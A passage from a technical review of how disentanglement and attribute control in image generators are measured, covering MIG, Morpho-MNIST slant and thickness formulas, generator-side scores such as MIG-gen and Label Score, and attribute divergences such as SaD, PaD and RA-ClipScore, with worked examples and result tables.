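They also tested whether good settings carry over. They chose the kind of VAE and penalty strength that did best on one score and one dataset, trained a new model with those settings, and compared it with a randomly selected model. The table shows how often the new model did at least as well.

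| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column applies to a developer with unlabelled photographs, and the advantage over a random choice there is small. Even with good settings, the developer doesn't know which seeds turned out well. The experiment covers only VAEs on simple images, so the percentages may not apply to other generators.

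The penalties made random samples of the encoder's codes nearly uncorrelated, as intended. But the average codes, which the scores use, often became more correlated as the penalty grew.

### Tests and corrections since 2025

Researchers still use these scores. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports the FactorVAE and disentanglement scores, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports those two and MIG. The second paper fits its regressors on 10,000 images and tests them on 5,000, as Locatello and colleagues did.

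Which model ranks best also depends on the score. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared several VAEs on 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple coloured scenes, with three seeds each. One model had the highest disentanglement score (0.867) and FactorVAE score (0.996), which are both scores about codes. A β-VAE had the highest MIG and SAP, which are scores about factors, but its values were only 0.169 and 0.224.

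*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tested the scores on artificial encoders of known quality, using between 50 and 5,000 samples. MIG and the disentanglement score needed roughly 500 samples or more to be reliable, while scores that match codes to factors by correlation were reliable at every sample size. When factors were correlated, MIG and the disentanglement score changed depending on whether the correlation was positive or negative, particularly with few factors. When one factor was a function of another, the disentanglement score could fall even for an encoder that had recovered every factor perfectly. Real attributes are often correlated (few children have beards), so these problems matter more for photographs than for dSprites, where the factors are independent.

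Ordinary scores treat a factor as poorly disentangled when a model represents it along a direction that combines several codes. To correct this, *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) estimates a direction for each factor and computes versions of the FactorVAE score and MIG along these directions instead of along single codes.

For generator 2, the right directions are the two diagonals, and it should get corrected scores as high as generator 1's. That is reasonable if the user can move along any direction, but misleading if the user has one slider per code.

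### Why rotation is hard

Almost every model has trouble with rotation on dSprites. Kim and Mnih's best models found scale and position but struggled with rotation and shape. Part of the difficulty comes from symmetry in the images. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an oval after a half turn, and only the heart looks different at every angle.

If the 40 angles are evenly spaced, 9 degrees apart, an image of a heart determines the angle exactly, which gives ln 40, or 3.69 nats, of information. An oval narrows the angle to two possibilities and a square to four, which gives 3.00 and 2.30 nats. The average over the three shapes is 3.00 nats, so even a perfect encoder can recover only 81% of the recorded information about rotation, and MIG for this factor cannot exceed 0.81. This ambiguity also affects the vote. In a batch fixed at 100 degrees, an encoder might assign 100 degrees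 to the hearts and 10 degrees to the squares, so the rotation code would vary even though the recorded factor does not.

A second difficulty is that angles form a circle, so a single code that runs from 0 to 359 degrees puts two nearly identical images at opposite ends. Eastwood and Williams found that models spread the teapot's azimuth over several codes, some of which resembled its sine and cosine. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same arrangement. The sine and cosine together identify the angle exactly, but each carries the same amount of information about it, so the gap that MIG measures is 0.

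Lin and colleagues found that leading methods also failed on a version of dSprites built from polar coordinates, which describe a position by an angle and a distance.

Most of this does not apply to MNIST slant, because handwritten digits lean by limited amounts and never turn full circle. A low score for rotation on dSprites is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could control the slant of a digit.

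### Encoders and generators

The four scores test the mapping from images to codes, while attribute control depends on the mapping from codes to images, so a score can misrepresent control. InfoGAN's Q is trained on generated images, but computing the scores requires applying it to dataset images. If the two kinds of image differ, Q may infer the wrong codes, and a generator whose codes work well may get a low score. A model may also score well despite poor control, for example if its encoder infers slant correctly from every digit but its generator thickens the strokes whenever someone raises the slant code.

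The scores also ignore the size of an effect. Rescaling a code does not change its mutual information or squared correlation with slant, and the FactorVAE vote divides each code by its standard deviation. A code that tips a digit by 5 degrees instead of the requested 20 can therefore get a perfect score.

Nie and colleagues compare the encoder to an art critic, who can tell styles of painting apart but may not be able to paint a good picture. They knew of no clear evidence that a model with a better-disentangled encoder always has a better-disentangled generator, and they introduced MIG-gen, a version of MIG for generators, to measure the generator's disentanglement directly.

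## Measuring slant and stroke thickness in generated digits

Checking a generator directly requires a probe, which is a classifier, regressor or formula that measures one attribute of any image. For handwritten digits, the probe can be a formula. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019) published formulas for stroke thickness, stroke length, slant, width and height. They knew of no earlier work that measured generated images this way to assess disentanglement.

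### Measuring thickness

MNIST digits are so small that counting pixels would give coarse values. Castro and colleagues therefore prepare each image in four steps.

1. Enlarge the image four times in each direction, to 112 by 112 pixels, with smooth interpolation.
2. Convert it to pure black and white, with the threshold at half of the image's own intensity range. A fixed threshold could erase faint digits.
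3. For every pixel inside the digit, calculate the distance to the nearest point on the digit's edge. This is the distance transform.
4. Find the skeleton, which consists of the pixels that are equally far from two or more edge points. It runs along the middle of each stroke.

The black-and-white version looked almost identical to the original when shrunk back to 28 by 28 pixels, so these steps seem to lose little detail.

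At a skeleton pixel, the distance to the edge is half the width of the stroke, which gives the formula for thickness:

thickness = 2 × average distance to the edge over all skeleton pixels

If the average distance is 7 pixels on the enlarged grid, the thickness is 14 enlarged pixels, or 3.5 original ones.

The skeleton also approximates the path of the pen, so its total length serves as the stroke length. Width and height come from a parallelogram that holds 98% of the ink in each direction, with a horizontal top and bottom and sides that lean at the digit's slant. An upright box would overstate the width of a leaning digit, so a code that changed only the slant would appear to change the width as well.

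### Slant and rotation

The slant formula uses second-order moments, which describe how a digit's ink spreads around its centre. Let x be the intensity of the pixel in column i and row j, with rows counted downwards, and let ī and j̄ be the column and row of the ink's centre.

S₁₁ = sum over all pixels of x × (i − ī)²

S₂₂ = sum over all pixels of x × (j − j̄)²

S₁₂ = sum over all pixels of x × (i − ī) × (j − j̄)

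slant = arctan( −S₁₂ / S₂₂ )

For example, a stroke could have three equally dark pixels: one at the centre, one a column to the right and two rows up, and one a column to the left and two rows down. Then S₁₂ is −2 + 0 − 2 = −4, and S₂₂ is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The slant is arctan(0.5), or 26.6 degrees, and the positive sign means the stroke leans right.

This angle describes a shear, which slides each row of the image sideways in proportion to its height. A shear leaves horizontal strokes horizontal, so the top bar of a 7 stays level while its stem leans further. A rotation turns the whole digit and tips the bar too. Castro and colleagues note that a rotation angle would need a different formula:

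rotation = ½ arctan( 2S₁₂ / (S₂₂ − S₁₁) )

For the three-pixel stroke, this also gives 26.6 degrees, apart from the sign. The two formulas agree for any thin straight line that is closer to vertical than to horizontal, but not for digits with some breadth. Suppose the horizontal standard deviation of an upright digit's ink is half the vertical one. After a 20-degree shear, the slant formula gives 20 degrees and the rotation formula gives 25. After a 20-degree rotation instead, the rotation formula gives 20 and the slant formula gives 15.

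If a developer wants a code to rotate digits by 20 degrees and it does exactly that, a developer who checks it with the slant formula would wrongly conclude that it falls 5 degrees short. Anyone checking a code therefore has to decide whether it should control rotation or slant. Slant is the natural choice for handwriting, and character-recognition systems commonly remove it before they classify a digit. The InfoGAN code that Chen and colleagues described as rotation might control slant instead, since rotated and slanted digits look much alike.

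### Partial correlation between codes and attributes

To match the measurements to the codes, Castro and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of codes at random, generated a digit from each and measured all its attributes. They calculated the partial correlation between each code and each attribute, which is their correlation with the other codes held constant.

Partial correlation removes the influence of the other codes from both sides. One linear formula predicts the attribute from the other codes, and a second predicts the code of interest from them. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of prediction errors, and it lies between −1 and 1. In practice, a single matrix gives all the values for an attribute:

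r(i) = −P(1, i+1) / √( P(1, 1) × P(i+1, i+1) )

Here r(i) is the partial correlation between code i and the attribute. P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the attribute and all the codes, with the attribute in position 1 and code i in position i+1.

A ten-way code needs separate treatment because its values are categories. Castro and colleagues gave each category its own yes-or-no variable. When correlating one of these variables, they held the other codes constant but not the other nine variables. The ten always add up to 1, so holding nine constant would fix the tenth and leave nothing to correlate.

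The results form a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each code. If a row has one large value and the rest are near 0, a single code accounts for the attribute, as far as a linear relationship can show. The digit generators with mixing angle θ give examples of rows without this pattern. The table gives thickness in standard deviations, measured with the same random error as before.

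| Mixing angle θ | Partial correlation of c1 with thickness | Partial correlation of c2 with thickness | Change in thickness per unit of c1 | Change in thickness per unit of c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (generator 1) | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 30° | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 45° (generator 2) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At 10 degrees, c2 barely affects thickness, yet its partial correlation with thickness is 0.48. Holding c1 constant removes nearly all the variation in thickness, so even a small effect of c2 accounts for a noticeable share of what remains. Partial correlation therefore measures how consistently a code affects an attribute, not how strongly. The values would usually be lower for a real InfoGAN, because its noise numbers also change the digits and the calculation doesn't hold them constant.

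The slope in a linear regression, −P(1, i+1) / P(1, 1), measures the size of the effect as the change in degrees or pixels for each unit of the code. A developer who wants a 20-degree slant needs this slope. Castro and colleagues point out that it is closely related to the partial correlation, but their charts show only partial correlations, scaled separately for each attribute.

Partial correlation also detects only linear effects. Suppose the strokes thicken whenever a slant code moves away from 0 in either direction. If the code is symmetric around 0, its partial correlation with thickness is 0 even when the side effect is large. Mutual information detects such an effect, which is one reason to also report MIG, as Castro and colleagues did.

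### Three InfoGAN experiments

Castro and colleagues trained three InfoGANs, each for 20 passes through its training data and without tuning any settings. To vary the data, they thinned some digits by about 70% and roughly doubled the stroke thickness of others. They also made swollen digits, with a bulge at a random point on a stroke, and fractured digits, with three small breaks.

| Model | Codes besides the ten-way code | Training digits |
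|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-A | Two continuous | Plain MNIST |
| InfoGAN-B | Three continuous | Plain, thinned and thickened |
| InfoGAN-C | Two continuous, two binary | Plain, swollen and fractured |

InfoGAN-A repeats the original MNIST experiment. One of its continuous codes captured most of the slant, while thickness was spread over several codes. One value of the ten-way code produced much narrower digits with shorter strokes, so it clearly corresponded to the digit 1. The measurements agree with Chen and colleagues, who saw a code for leaning digits and none for thickness.

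In InfoGAN-B, one continuous code controlled thickness and another controlled slant, and the MIG for thickness was much higher than in InfoGAN-A. But the thickness code also affected height, because thicker digits tend to be taller, and the ten-way code accounted for a noticeable part of the slant. InfoGAN-B differs from InfoGAN-A in two ways, an extra code and more variation in thickness, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

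For both models, the researchers first analyzed real test digits, using InfoGAN's network Q to infer their codes, then repeated the calculation with the 1,000 sampled codes and the digits generated from them. The two sets of results were almost indistinguishable, so for these models the encoder results were a fair guide to the generator's behavior. With 1,000 digits, chance alone produces partial correlations between about −0.06 and 0.06, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

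InfoGAN-C was meant to use its two binary codes for swelling and fractures, but neither code matched either kind of damage. Its ten-way code also seemed less clearly organised than in the other two models, and its overall MIG was 0.0507. A convolutional network trained with labels distinguished damaged digits from plain ones with 97.5% accuracy, so the damage was detectable. The MIG calculation used inferred codes for test digits and the records of which ones the researchers had damaged, so it shows the failure only on the encoder's side. Generated digits have no such records, and none of the five formulas measures swelling or fractures.

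Castro and colleagues analysed one trained model per setting and warned that another run with the same settings might behave differently. This is a serious limit for InfoGAN, because Kim and Mnih found that its MNIST codes changed roles between training runs. One model with separate codes for slant and thickness therefore doesn't show that the method usually produces them. The experiments are better evidence for the measurements, which gave clear results for both a partial success and a failure.

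### Comparing collections of digits

The same formulas can compare a batch of generated digits with real ones. Castro and colleagues did this for a GAN with 64 latent dimensions (input numbers), a GAN with two and a β-VAE with 64. They described each digit by its measured attributes and calculated the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between generated and real digits. KID is also a squared MMD, but it uses Inception features and a different formula for similarity. An MMD of 0 means no measured difference between the two sets.

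| Generator | Squared MMD from real test digits (× 10⁻³) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, 64 dimensions | 0.792 | 1.569 | 0.31 |
| GAN, 64 dimensions | 1.458 | 1.650 | 0.19 |
| GAN, 2 dimensions | 8.876 | 1.807 | Below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the two distributions were the same. Only the GAN with two dimensions differed detectably from real digits, and plots of its attributes showed digits concentrated in a few regions. The other two results don't prove that those generators match the real distribution. With a standard error of 1.650, a result has to reach about 2.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss smaller differences. The test also depends on a setting the researchers chose by a rule they called fairly crude.

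This test can detect attributes with the wrong spread, and plots of the attributes then show which ones are responsible. A single FID value does not show this. But the test does not use the codes, so generators 1 and 2 would get the same result.

### Requesting a change to one digit

In a stricter test, the generator produces a counterfactual image, which shows what a particular picture would look like if one attribute were different. For example, it might produce the same handwritten 4 with strokes two pixels thicker. The researcher can then measure the new digit's stroke thickness and compare it with the requested thickness.

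Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built such a test from altered MNIST digits. They chose each digit's stroke thickness at random, with an average of 2.5 pixels, and made thicker digits brighter. On a scale from 0 to 255, a typical digit had a brightness of about 160 if its strokes were 2.5 pixels wide and about 232 if they were 3.5 pixels wide. Because they had written this rule, they could produce the correct image for any request and compare a model's image with it.

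They trained three VAE-based models. In the first, the image did not depend on thickness or brightness. In the second, it depended on both, but a change in thickness did not affect brightness. The third also included the rule that thicker digits are brighter.

Random samples from the three models looked equally good. But when the researchers requested different thicknesses, the first model produced identical digits, while the measured thickness in the other two matched the request about equally well. The researchers then asked for strokes two pixels thicker and compared the results with the correct images. The average error per pixel was 41.6 for the first model, 31.8 for the second, which thickened the digits without brightening them, and 17.6 for the third. A trained model can therefore ignore an input without random samples revealing it, although the researchers compared those samples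 by eye and not with FID.

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, repeated the test with a GAN-based model and added slant. They requested a hundred random values of each attribute and measured the results. On average, the measured values matched the requested ones, with some scatter. The median error in thickness was 0.408 pixels, about a sixth of the width of a 2.5-pixel stroke, against 0.253 for the model of Pawlowski and colleagues. The GAN-based model did better on brightness, with a median error of 10.7 against 12.5.

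A generator should change the requested attribute accurately without altering the rest of the digit. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately diffusion models change an attribute and how well they preserve the original digit. They measured slant, thickness and brightness with the Morpho-MNIST functions and identified the digit with a trained classifier. Their models have a guidance setting that makes generated digits follow the requested attributes more closely. The table shows results for one of their models when the request changes the slant.

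| Guidance | Slant error | Thickness error | Digit recognised correctly | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 2.8% | 96.6% | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 15.3% | 2.2% | 99.0% | 0.020 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 1.9% | 99.8% | 0.033 |
| 4.5 | 6.7% | 1.9% | 99.9% | 0.037 |

(The reconstruction error is the average difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the original and the model's output when the request changes nothing.)

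Stronger guidance made the slant more accurate but preserved less of the original digit. The slant percentages look large partly because many digits are nearly upright, and an error of one degree on a slant of two degrees counts as 50%. The same experiment shows why five formulas are not enough. VCI, an earlier method that Rasal and colleagues tested for comparison, had reasonable errors of 9.1% for slant and 3.1% for thickness, yet the classifier recognised the correct digit in only 90.0% of the images after the slant was changed. Some of the failures may be the classifier's own mistakes, but a code that often turned one digit into another could still pass a check of slant and thickness.

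*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, with a method that is meant to change the digit but keep the handwriting style. One could use the formulas to check that slant and thickness stay the same.

In the data that Pawlowski and colleagues used for their test, a thicker digit should also be brighter, so a code for thickness should not leave every other attribute unchanged. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied this problem with coloured digits, using four sets of rules about which attributes affect which. They trained three kinds of model on each set. The first changes only the requested attribute, the second also changes any attribute statistically associated with it, and the third also changes only the attributes it affects under the rules. They measured thickness and brightness with the Morpho-MNIST tools and calculated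 the log-likelihood of the measured values under the true rules, where higher (less negative) values are better.

In one set of rules, thickness affects brightness but not the reverse. When the researchers changed thickness, the log-likelihood of the resulting brightness was −7.03 for the first kind of model, which wrongly left brightness alone, and −4.17 for the second. When they changed brightness, the log-likelihood of thickness was −2.19 for the first kind and −5.25 for the second, which wrongly changed thickness. Across all four sets of rules, the third kind was always the best or not significantly worse than the best, but it depends on knowing the right rules. When the researchers reversed the direction of every effect in one set, it did as badly as the worse of the other two. A low score for side effects is therefore meaningful only if someone has decided which attributes should change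 together.

### Attributes that a formula can measure

Castro and colleagues applied the same steps to the USPS digits, which are only 16 by 16 pixels. They left out slant because the dataset's makers had already removed it. They also expected the formulas to work on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten symbols from 50 alphabets, and suggested measuring the position and size of generated dSprites shapes from their moments. Researchers could then check generators directly on dSprites, which they mostly use to test encoders.

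Measured attributes can help with training as well as testing. In *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, Pati and Lerch (2020) trained VAEs so that one code follows one continuous attribute. This method requires a value of that attribute for each training example.

The formulas are meaningful only if a generated image looks like a digit. A shapeless blur still has a width and a height, but Castro and colleagues expect the measurements of such images, taken together, to differ strikingly from those of real digits. The formulas also require clear strokes on a plain background. No formula this simple exists for a smile or a hairstyle.

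A trained network can replace the formula, but it adds errors of its own. Castro and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict a digit's thickness. The best, a convolutional network, had a root-mean-square error of 0.279 pixels relative to the formula, and the worst had 0.467. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) used trained networks to measure thickness and brightness in generated digits even though formulas were available. Part of any error measured this way can come from the measuring network instead of the generator. The 0.279-pixel error is slightly larger than the median thickness error of 0.253 pixels that Dash and colleagues reported for the better of their two models.

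## Checking requested attributes with trained classifiers and regressors

The digit formulas cannot measure attributes in photographs or rendered scenes, so researchers use a trained network instead. They use a classifier for categorical attributes, such as hair colour, and a regressor for attributes on a scale, such as age.

1. Choose a value for each attribute that the generator should control.
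2. Generate an image from those values and a fresh draw of the noise codes.
3. Run the probe on the image. Its training should be separate from the generator's, because an encoder that learned alongside the generator (such as InfoGAN's Q) may share its mistakes.
4. Repeat for thousands of images and compare the readings with the requests.

For a face generator with an age setting, this procedure can test whether a face requested at 60 looks 60, whether changing the age from 40 to 60 leaves sex, pose and hairstyle unchanged, and whether requests for 45, 50 and 55 give ages in between. A generator that jumps from a young face to an old one at 50 could give correct ages at 40 and 60 but fail to produce a 50-year-old face. Checking for side effects requires an additional probe for each attribute that should stay the same.

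### MIG-gen and L2-gen

Nie and colleagues designed MIG-gen and L2-gen for datasets in which every factor is recorded. They tested the metrics on Isaac3D, a set of 737,280 rendered images of a kitchen where a robot arm holds an object. Nine factors determine each image, including the object's shape and colour, the camera's height and the arm's position. Each factor takes values from 0 to 1. A separate "oracle" encoder, trained on the whole dataset with its recorded factors, estimates all nine values from an image.

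MIG-gen = average over all codes of (I_best − I_second) / H

L2-gen = average over all images of √( sum over factors of (reading − request)² )

For each code, I_best and I_second are the highest and second-highest mutual information between the requested value and any one of the oracle's readings. H is an entropy that scales the result, as in MIG. Because MIG-gen compares the readings for each code, rather than the codes for each factor as MIG does, a code that changes two attributes at once lowers MIG-gen but may not lower MIG.

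Like MIG, MIG-gen does not measure the size of an effect. It also does not depend on which code controls which factor, so a generator that swapped its codes for slant and thickness could still get a perfect score. L2-gen detects both wrong effect sizes and swapped codes.

Nie and colleagues used the two scores to evaluate Semi-StyleGAN, a version of StyleGAN that has one code per factor and learns from a few labelled images among many unlabelled ones. On Isaac3D, they labelled 0.1% of the images, about 740. One term in the training objective rewards the generator when the model's own encoder can recover the requested codes from the generated image. They removed or changed parts of the objective one at a time.

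| Training on Isaac3D | MIG (encoder) | MIG-gen | L2-gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 0.812 | 0.965 | 0.052 |
| Without a term that encourages smooth changes | 0.765 | 0.945 | 0.072 |
| Encoder also trained to recover codes from generated images | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.283 |
| Without the generator's reward for recoverable codes | 0.719 | 0.130 | 1.514 |

In the last row, the encoder could still learn from the labelled images, so its MIG fell only from 0.812 to 0.719, while MIG-gen fell from 0.965 to 0.130. An encoder trained on those labels alone reached a MIG of 0.731. L2-gen was 1.514, close to the average of about 1.53 expected if each factor's values are evenly spaced and the images are unrelated to the requests, so the generator practically ignored its codes. On Falcor3D, a rendered living room, removing the same term lowered MIG from 0.704 to 0.680 and MIG-gen from 0.754 to 0.034,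 which shows that attribute control can disappear with little change in an encoder-side score.

Nie and colleagues also suggest a possible trade-off between a good encoder and a good generator, partly because MIG rises and MIG-gen falls in the third row. The evidence for this is weaker, because the standard deviations in that row are 0.120 for MIG and 0.087 for MIG-gen, and the same change lowered both scores on Falcor3D.

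The oracle needed labels for all 737,280 images, about a thousand times as many as the generator needed. A rendering program produces these labels automatically, but photographs don't come with them.

### Changing one property of a face

For photographs, researchers can use networks that others have trained. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Disentangled and Controllable Face Image Generation via 3D Imitative-Contrastive Learning* to test DiscoFaceGAN, a face generator with separate codes for identity, expression, lighting and pose, and noise codes for everything else. They trained it to imitate computer-rendered 3D faces with the same settings. Later in training, they also penalised unwanted differences between pairs of generated faces that differed in one code.

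Their disentanglement score measures whether the other properties stay stable when one code varies.

1. Pick a factor, such as pose, and draw 1,000 random settings of the other three.
2. For each setting, generate ten faces with different poses, which makes 10,000 images.
3. Estimate all four properties in every image. A face recognition network measures identity, and a network that reconstructs a 3D face from a picture measures the rest.
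4. Calculate the variance of each property within each group of ten and average it over the groups.
5. Divide each result by the variance of the same property in real faces. Call this number σ.

The score for factor i is then a product over the other three factors:

DS(i) = product over all j other than i of σ(i) / σ(j)

Suppose σ is 0.8 for pose and 0.2 for each of the other properties. Each ratio is 4, and the score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The cube root of a score is the typical ratio.

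| Training | Identity | Expression | Lighting | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN training | 0.83 | 1.98 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| With imitation of rendered faces | 13.4 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 31.6 |
| With imitation and paired comparisons | 7.85 | 80.4 | 489 | 36.7 |

The lighting score of 489 corresponds to a typical ratio of 7.9, and the identity score of 7.85 corresponds to 2.0, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Multiplying the ratios can also hide a serious side effect. Ratios of 100, 10 and 0.5 give a score of 500, even though one property that should have stayed the same varied twice as much as the requested one.

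The score for identity fell when Deng and colleagues added the paired comparisons. They attributed this to the reconstruction network, whose estimates were slightly unstable when the identity changed.

DS does not compare the images with the requests, so a generator that turned every head left when asked for right would score just as well. It also covers only four properties, and hair is not one of them, although Deng and colleagues found that, without the paired comparisons, a change in lighting could disturb the hair.

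### Requested and obtained angles

When a setting has natural units, a researcher can simply measure how far each image is from the request. *Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) introduced CcGAN, a GAN that takes a continuous number as its condition, and RC-49, a dataset of 49 rendered chairs seen from different angles. The usual measure on this dataset is the Label Score, where lower is better:

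Label Score = average over all images of | angle read by the regressor − requested angle |

*Continuous Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks (cGAN) with Generator Regularization* uses a standard image network as the regressor and a second network to recognise which of the 49 chairs each image shows, which tests whether the generator still produces a variety of chairs at each angle. The paper also withholds some angles from training. In one arrangement, the generator trains on angles below 7.5 degrees and between 22.5 and 37.5 degrees, and is tested on those in between. This checks whether the angle works as a continuous control or only at the trained values.

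Recent research on diffusion models uses the same measure. *Efficient Covariance-Aware Vicinal Latent Diffusion for Continuous Conditional Image Generation* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model called CAViLD on RC-49, on UTKFace (faces labelled with ages from 1 to 60) and on Steering Angle (photographs of the road labelled with the car's steering angle). On RC-49, CAViLD missed the requested angle by 1.07 degrees on average. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, fine-tuned on the same dataset and conditioned through text, missed by 28.7 degrees. The angles in RC-49 run from 0.1 to 89.9 degrees, so a generator that ignored the request would miss by about 30.

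Ding and colleagues also report the sliding FID (SFID), which averages FID over windows of neighbouring labels. SFID takes the condition into account, but it can rank models differently from the angle error. The table shows four models on Steering Angle at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Model | SFID | Angle error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-NDA (GAN) | 0.967 | 8.34 |
| CCDM (diffusion) | 0.902 | 23.06 |
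| iCCDM (diffusion) | 0.582 | 4.74 |
| CAViLD (diffusion) | 0.371 | 3.45 |

CCDM has a slightly better SFID than Dual-NDA, but its angle error is almost three times as large. The same disagreement appeared when Ding and colleagues changed one part of their model at a time, using 64-by-64-pixel images. Moving the diffusion process from pixels to a compressed representation nearly halved SFID, from 0.501 to 0.270, but raised the angle error from 4.89 to 5.81 degrees. A later change to the way the model follows its condition made SFID slightly worse, from 0.257 to 0.272, but cut the angle error from 5.50 to 3.95 degrees.

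Attribute error is not enough on its own either. On UTKFace at 192 by 192 pixels, the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the lowest age error of eleven models, at 5.19 years. However, its SFID was much worse than CAViLD's (1.682 against 0.424), and its images at a given age were far less diverse (0.383 against 1.193).

An average error also doesn't show how the obtained strength follows the requested strength. Suppose one generator compresses the range, so that a request for 0 degrees gives 9, a request for 90 gives 81, and 45 is exact. Its average error is 4.5 degrees if all requests are equally common. Another generator is right on average at every angle but scatters around it with a standard deviation of 5.6 degrees. Its average error is also 4.5 degrees, so both get the same Label Score, even though the first can never reach the ends of the range. Fitting a line to the readings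 against the requests distinguishes them, with a slope of 0.8 for the compressed generator and 1 for the scattered one.

The same comparison works for any diffusion model slider with units, such as years of age. A slider without units, such as one that runs from −3 to 3 for "older", has no correct value to compare with. A researcher can still check whether the readings rise steadily and whether the same step has a similar effect on different faces.

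### Single-attribute and paired-attribute divergence

Probes can also measure how often attributes occur in a whole batch of images. In *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023) used CLIP, which turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, to score how strongly an image shows each attribute on a list. To compute this score, the Heterogeneous CLIPScore (HCS), they subtract the average training image from the image's numbers and the average attribute from the attribute's numbers, then measure how closely the two results point in the same direction.

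Two divergences compare these scores between real and generated images:

SaD = average over all attributes of KL( distribution in real images, distribution in generated images )

PaD = average over all pairs of attributes of KL( joint distribution in real images, joint distribution in generated images )

SaD is the single-attribute divergence and PaD is the paired-attribute divergence. Both are 0 when the distributions match. The usual 20 attributes form 190 pairs.

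Suppose that 10% of the people in a photo collection are babies, 20% have beards, and no baby has a beard. A generator matches both shares but combines the attributes at random, so 2% of its images show bearded babies. For yes-or-no attributes like these, SaD is 0, while the PaD for this pair is about 0.024.

Kim and colleagues tested the difference with three sets of 10,000 celebrity photographs containing equal numbers of men, women and people with glasses. Only men wore glasses in sets A and B, and only women did in set C. SaD was almost the same for A against B (1.52) as for A against C (1.51). PaD for the pair "men and eyeglasses" was 5.68 for A against B and 251.34 for A against C.

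They then compared eight face generators. ProjectedGAN, a GAN trained to match the features of a pretrained network, had the fifth-best FID (5.45) but the worst SaD and PaD, and its images included babies with beards. Across all eight generators, the rank correlation between FID and SaD was only 0.55.

The divergences can also be traced to specific attributes. On COCO captions, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had about twice the SaD of version 1.5 (48.23 against 24.37), and the largest shortfalls were in groups of people, plates and single people.

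Neither divergence uses the codes, however, so generators 1 and 2 would get the same SaD and the same PaD.

### RA-ClipScore

*RA-ClipScore*, published in August 2026, replaces the probe behind these divergences because an attribute's HCS score depends on which other attributes are on the list. When the researchers removed "long hair" from a list of six attributes, the score for "short hair" fell to nearly 0. When the list has two attributes, their scores are always exact opposites, even if the attributes mean the same thing.

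The new probe scores each attribute separately by comparing the image with the texts "This is a photo of …" and "This is a photo without …". It combines a score for the whole image with scores for small patches, which helps with details such as glasses.

The researchers used it to recompute SaD and PaD for four face generators: two GANs, and one latent diffusion model (LDM) run with 50 and with 200 denoising steps.

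| Generator | FID | SaD (× 10⁻³) | PaD (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2.94 | 2.25 | 4.9 |
| StyleGAN3 | 5.20 | 2.98 | 6.8 |
| LDM, 50 steps | 8.85 | 5.64 | 12.3 |
| LDM, 200 steps | 9.53 | 6.44 | 14.0 |

All three scores rank the generators in the same order. On ImageNet, SaD and FID also ranked three generators identically, but the gaps differed greatly in size. StyleGAN-XL and an LDM had FIDs of 2.91 and 4.23, but SaDs of 0.77 and 362.92. The LDM's SaD had a standard deviation of 1,114 across classes, so a minority of classes probably accounts for most of its average.

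Agreement on seven results is limited evidence that the rankings agree in general, and the comparison leaves out ProjectedGAN, for which FID and the older version of SaD disagreed sharply. The agreement may also be partly due to the calculation, because *RA-ClipScore* fits Gaussians to the attribute scores, as FID does to Inception features, while Kim and colleagues used a more flexible estimate that can have several peaks.

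The main benefit is the breakdown by attribute. Bald heads contributed most to the LDM's divergence, and running more denoising steps made this worse. Kim and colleagues had also found a higher SaD with 200 steps than with 50, and attributed the increase to extra fine detail such as earrings and necklaces. FID improved slightly with the extra steps in their experiment, from 12.18 to 11.86, but got worse in the newer experiment.

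*RA-ClipScore* also compares where things appear. A regional version of SaD takes the average score for each patch in real images and subtracts the average for the same patch in generated images. It showed that BigGAN usually generates electric guitars at a diagonal of about 45 degrees, while real photographs show them in many poses.

In a study with 29 people, this regional score matched the majority's choice of the more faithfully varied set of images in all 20 comparisons. Its correlation with their choices was 1.0, compared with 0.50 for FID. But the researchers chose object classes with clear spatial biases and paired a generator with a high regional score against one with a lower score. The result shows that people notice large spatial biases, but it probably overstates the score's advantage in ordinary cases.

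### How probe errors distort the result

Every check in this section assumes that the probe's output is correct. If it is wrong, the generator may appear worse or better than it is.

Random errors in the classifier or regressor make a generator look worse. Suppose an age regressor has a root-mean-square error of 3 years and a generator misses the requested age by a root-mean-square of 5 years. If the two errors are unrelated, the measured error is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 years. A perfect generator would have a measured error of 3 years. This matters most when comparing good generators, because the regressor's share of the measured error grows as the generator improves.

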